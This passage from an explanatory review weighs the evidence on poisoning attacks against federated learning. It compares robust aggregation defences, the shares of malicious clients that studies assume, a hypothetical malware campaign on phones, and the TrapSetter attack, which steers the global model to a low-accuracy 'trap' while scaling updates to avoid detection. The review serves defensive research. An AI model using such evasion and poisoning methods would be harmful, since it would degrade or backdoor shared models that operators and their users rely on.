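XFED did about as much damage as PoisonedFL against the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. It did clearly more against SignGuard and FLAME, which failed to flag its updates as unusual. Randomly sampling clients did not protect any of the defences except FLTrust, which relies on trusted data.

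FLTrust succeeded with 100 trusted examples spread over the classes. But in a smaller system trained on the same data, drawing 70% of the trusted examples from one class lowered accuracy from 73.9% to 61.9% even without an attack. FLTrust also failed against PoisonedFL in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

Mouri and colleagues conclude that averaging alone is not enough to protect real systems, and say they disagree with Shejwalkar and colleagues. But their experiments do not test the disputed case. They made between 1% and 30% of clients malicious, whereas the earlier study allowed only 0.01% for model poisoning. With SignGuard, 20% malicious clients made the model useless, while 5% lowered accuracy by 22 points. It is unknown how much damage 0.01% would do.

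They answer that malware could infect a significant share of clients in one campaign. They describe a hypothetical attack on a system like Gboard, in which a malicious app infects phones, detects when federated training starts and alters the update before the phone sends it. Each phone acts alone, so the attacker doesn't have to coordinate them through a central control that defenders could shut down, but still has to break into them. The example makes a large share of malicious clients somewhat more plausible but doesn't show that it is likely.

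Mouri and colleagues partly agree with the study they criticise about small groups of organisations, since they too call coordinated attacks on several secure networks unrealistic. Yet most of their experiments simulate such groups with a fifth of the members compromised.

### Differences between clients

Evidence is mixed for another objection to the reassuring results, that simple defences struggle when clients hold different data. The simulations by Shejwalkar and colleagues already used uneven data, and norm clipping still worked at low attacker shares. The damage from XFED on handwritten digits stayed roughly the same as the data became more skewed. On Purchase the damage fell, because accuracy without an attack also fell, leaving less accuracy to lose.

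Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, looked for the effect of attacks in clients' local training. Each honest client recorded the length of its parameter vector after every local step, and the researchers measured how much these records differed between clients. The differences grew with the number of attackers and the strength of inner-product manipulation, so the researchers treat them as a rough measure of the attackers' power. Skewed data also produced larger differences than evenly shuffled data, but on Fashion-MNIST the differences peaked at an intermediate level of skew, possibly because an attacker learns less from honest updates when they disagree strongly. The measure therefore can't fully separate the effect of the attack from that of the data.

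Differences between devices can also weaken an attack. Chen and colleagues tested attacks on uneven data with slow phones, dropped connections, small shares of attackers and randomly selected devices. Attack results varied much more between datasets and between rounds. Several attacks that had looked consistently strong became ineffective or visibly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy, which would make a backdoor easier to notice. They conclude that idealised tests often overstate the risk.

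Two of their examples show how much an experiment can assume. If a server draws 10 of 100 clients per round, an attacker must compromise about 70 clients to have a 99% chance of at least four being drawn in a round. If an attack needs one particular client to take part in five consecutive rounds, the chance is 0.001%. With ten attackers among the 100 clients, however, there is about a 13% chance that each of the five rounds includes at least one attacker.

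### A server that switches defences

The 2024 study by Yue and colleagues partly supports both sides. It simulated 30 clients, all taking part in every round, with up to 40% Byzantine. The server had no information about the type of attack or the number of attackers. In each round, it applied six aggregation rules, tested each resulting model on 100 of its own examples, and kept the best model.

No single rule was best throughout. Centered clipping, DnC and SignGuard sometimes did worse than the median or the trimmed mean, especially under inner-product manipulation. The switching server was not always the most accurate, but it avoided the collapses that each fixed rule suffered under some attack. It took 0.3 to 1.2 seconds per round, about three to five times as long as Krum. Choosing a rule at random failed badly under some attacks. Ten test examples were sometimes too few to choose well,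 and increasing the number from 100 to 1,000 helped little.

So far, this supports the view that fairly simple measures are quite effective. Plain averaging also did well when there were few attackers, so the researchers included it among the rules the server could choose in a later test.

They then designed an attack called TrapSetter against their own defence. The attacker predicts the next global model and searches nearby models for the one with the lowest accuracy. To keep the search small, the attacker varies only how far to move against honest progress and how far to move in a random direction. The attacker then uses the same algebra as the lemma about averaging to calculate which updates would bring the average to that "trap", and scales them down to avoid detection.

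When 30% of clients were attackers, TrapSetter lowered accuracy by about 8 to 10 points more than other attacks did. A version without access to honest updates also beat the other attacks in most cases. A defence that has withstood every known attack may therefore fail against a new one. However, the test assumed that nine of 30 organisations were attackers, and Shejwalkar and colleagues consider even one compromised client unlikely in this kind of system.

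### Evidence from deployed systems

Observations of real systems are much scarcer than simulations. A software survey by Chen and colleagues comes closest, comparing 14 federated-learning platforms from companies and universities. All 14 offer federated averaging, but only three (IBM's, Alibaba's and Flower) list robust rules such as Krum or Bulyan. Of the eight platforms that support real deployments and not just simulations, two list such a rule.

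This shows what the software offers, which may differ from what operators run, because a company can add a length limit in a few lines of code and may not disclose it. Still, the software's features suggest that many systems depend on attackers being rare or on checks outside the aggregation rule.

Neither Shejwalkar and colleagues nor Mouri and colleagues document a Byzantine attack on a deployed federated system. Shejwalkar and colleagues used public datasets because the data of real systems is proprietary. Mouri and colleagues cite real malware, including the Android programs Triada and Joker and the industrial sabotage program Stuxnet. These programs show that attackers can quietly take over many devices or a few well-protected ones, but none is an example of poisoned federated training. The dispute therefore rests on simulated damage and estimates of attackers' resources.

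Attacks could be happening even if no incidents are reported. Without access to the clients' data, the server can't tell an attacker's strange update from one sent by an honest client with unusual records. It may not even see individual updates. Seven of the nine company platforms in the survey support cryptographic methods that can hide them, such as secure aggregation or computing on encrypted data.

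The damage may not look like an attack, because a provider without a reliable benchmark can't tell that its model should have been better. Even a provider that notices a sudden failure may blame a software fault, return to a saved model and investigate no further.

The lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence that crude attacks are rare than that subtle ones are. An update multiplied by $10^{20}$ would wreck a model trained by plain averaging, and the operator could hardly miss it. If such attacks were common, engineers would probably have added checks on the length of updates, and someone would probably have described the failures. An attack that slightly lowers accuracy or plants a backdoor may leave the operator with exactly the same records as if no attack had happened.
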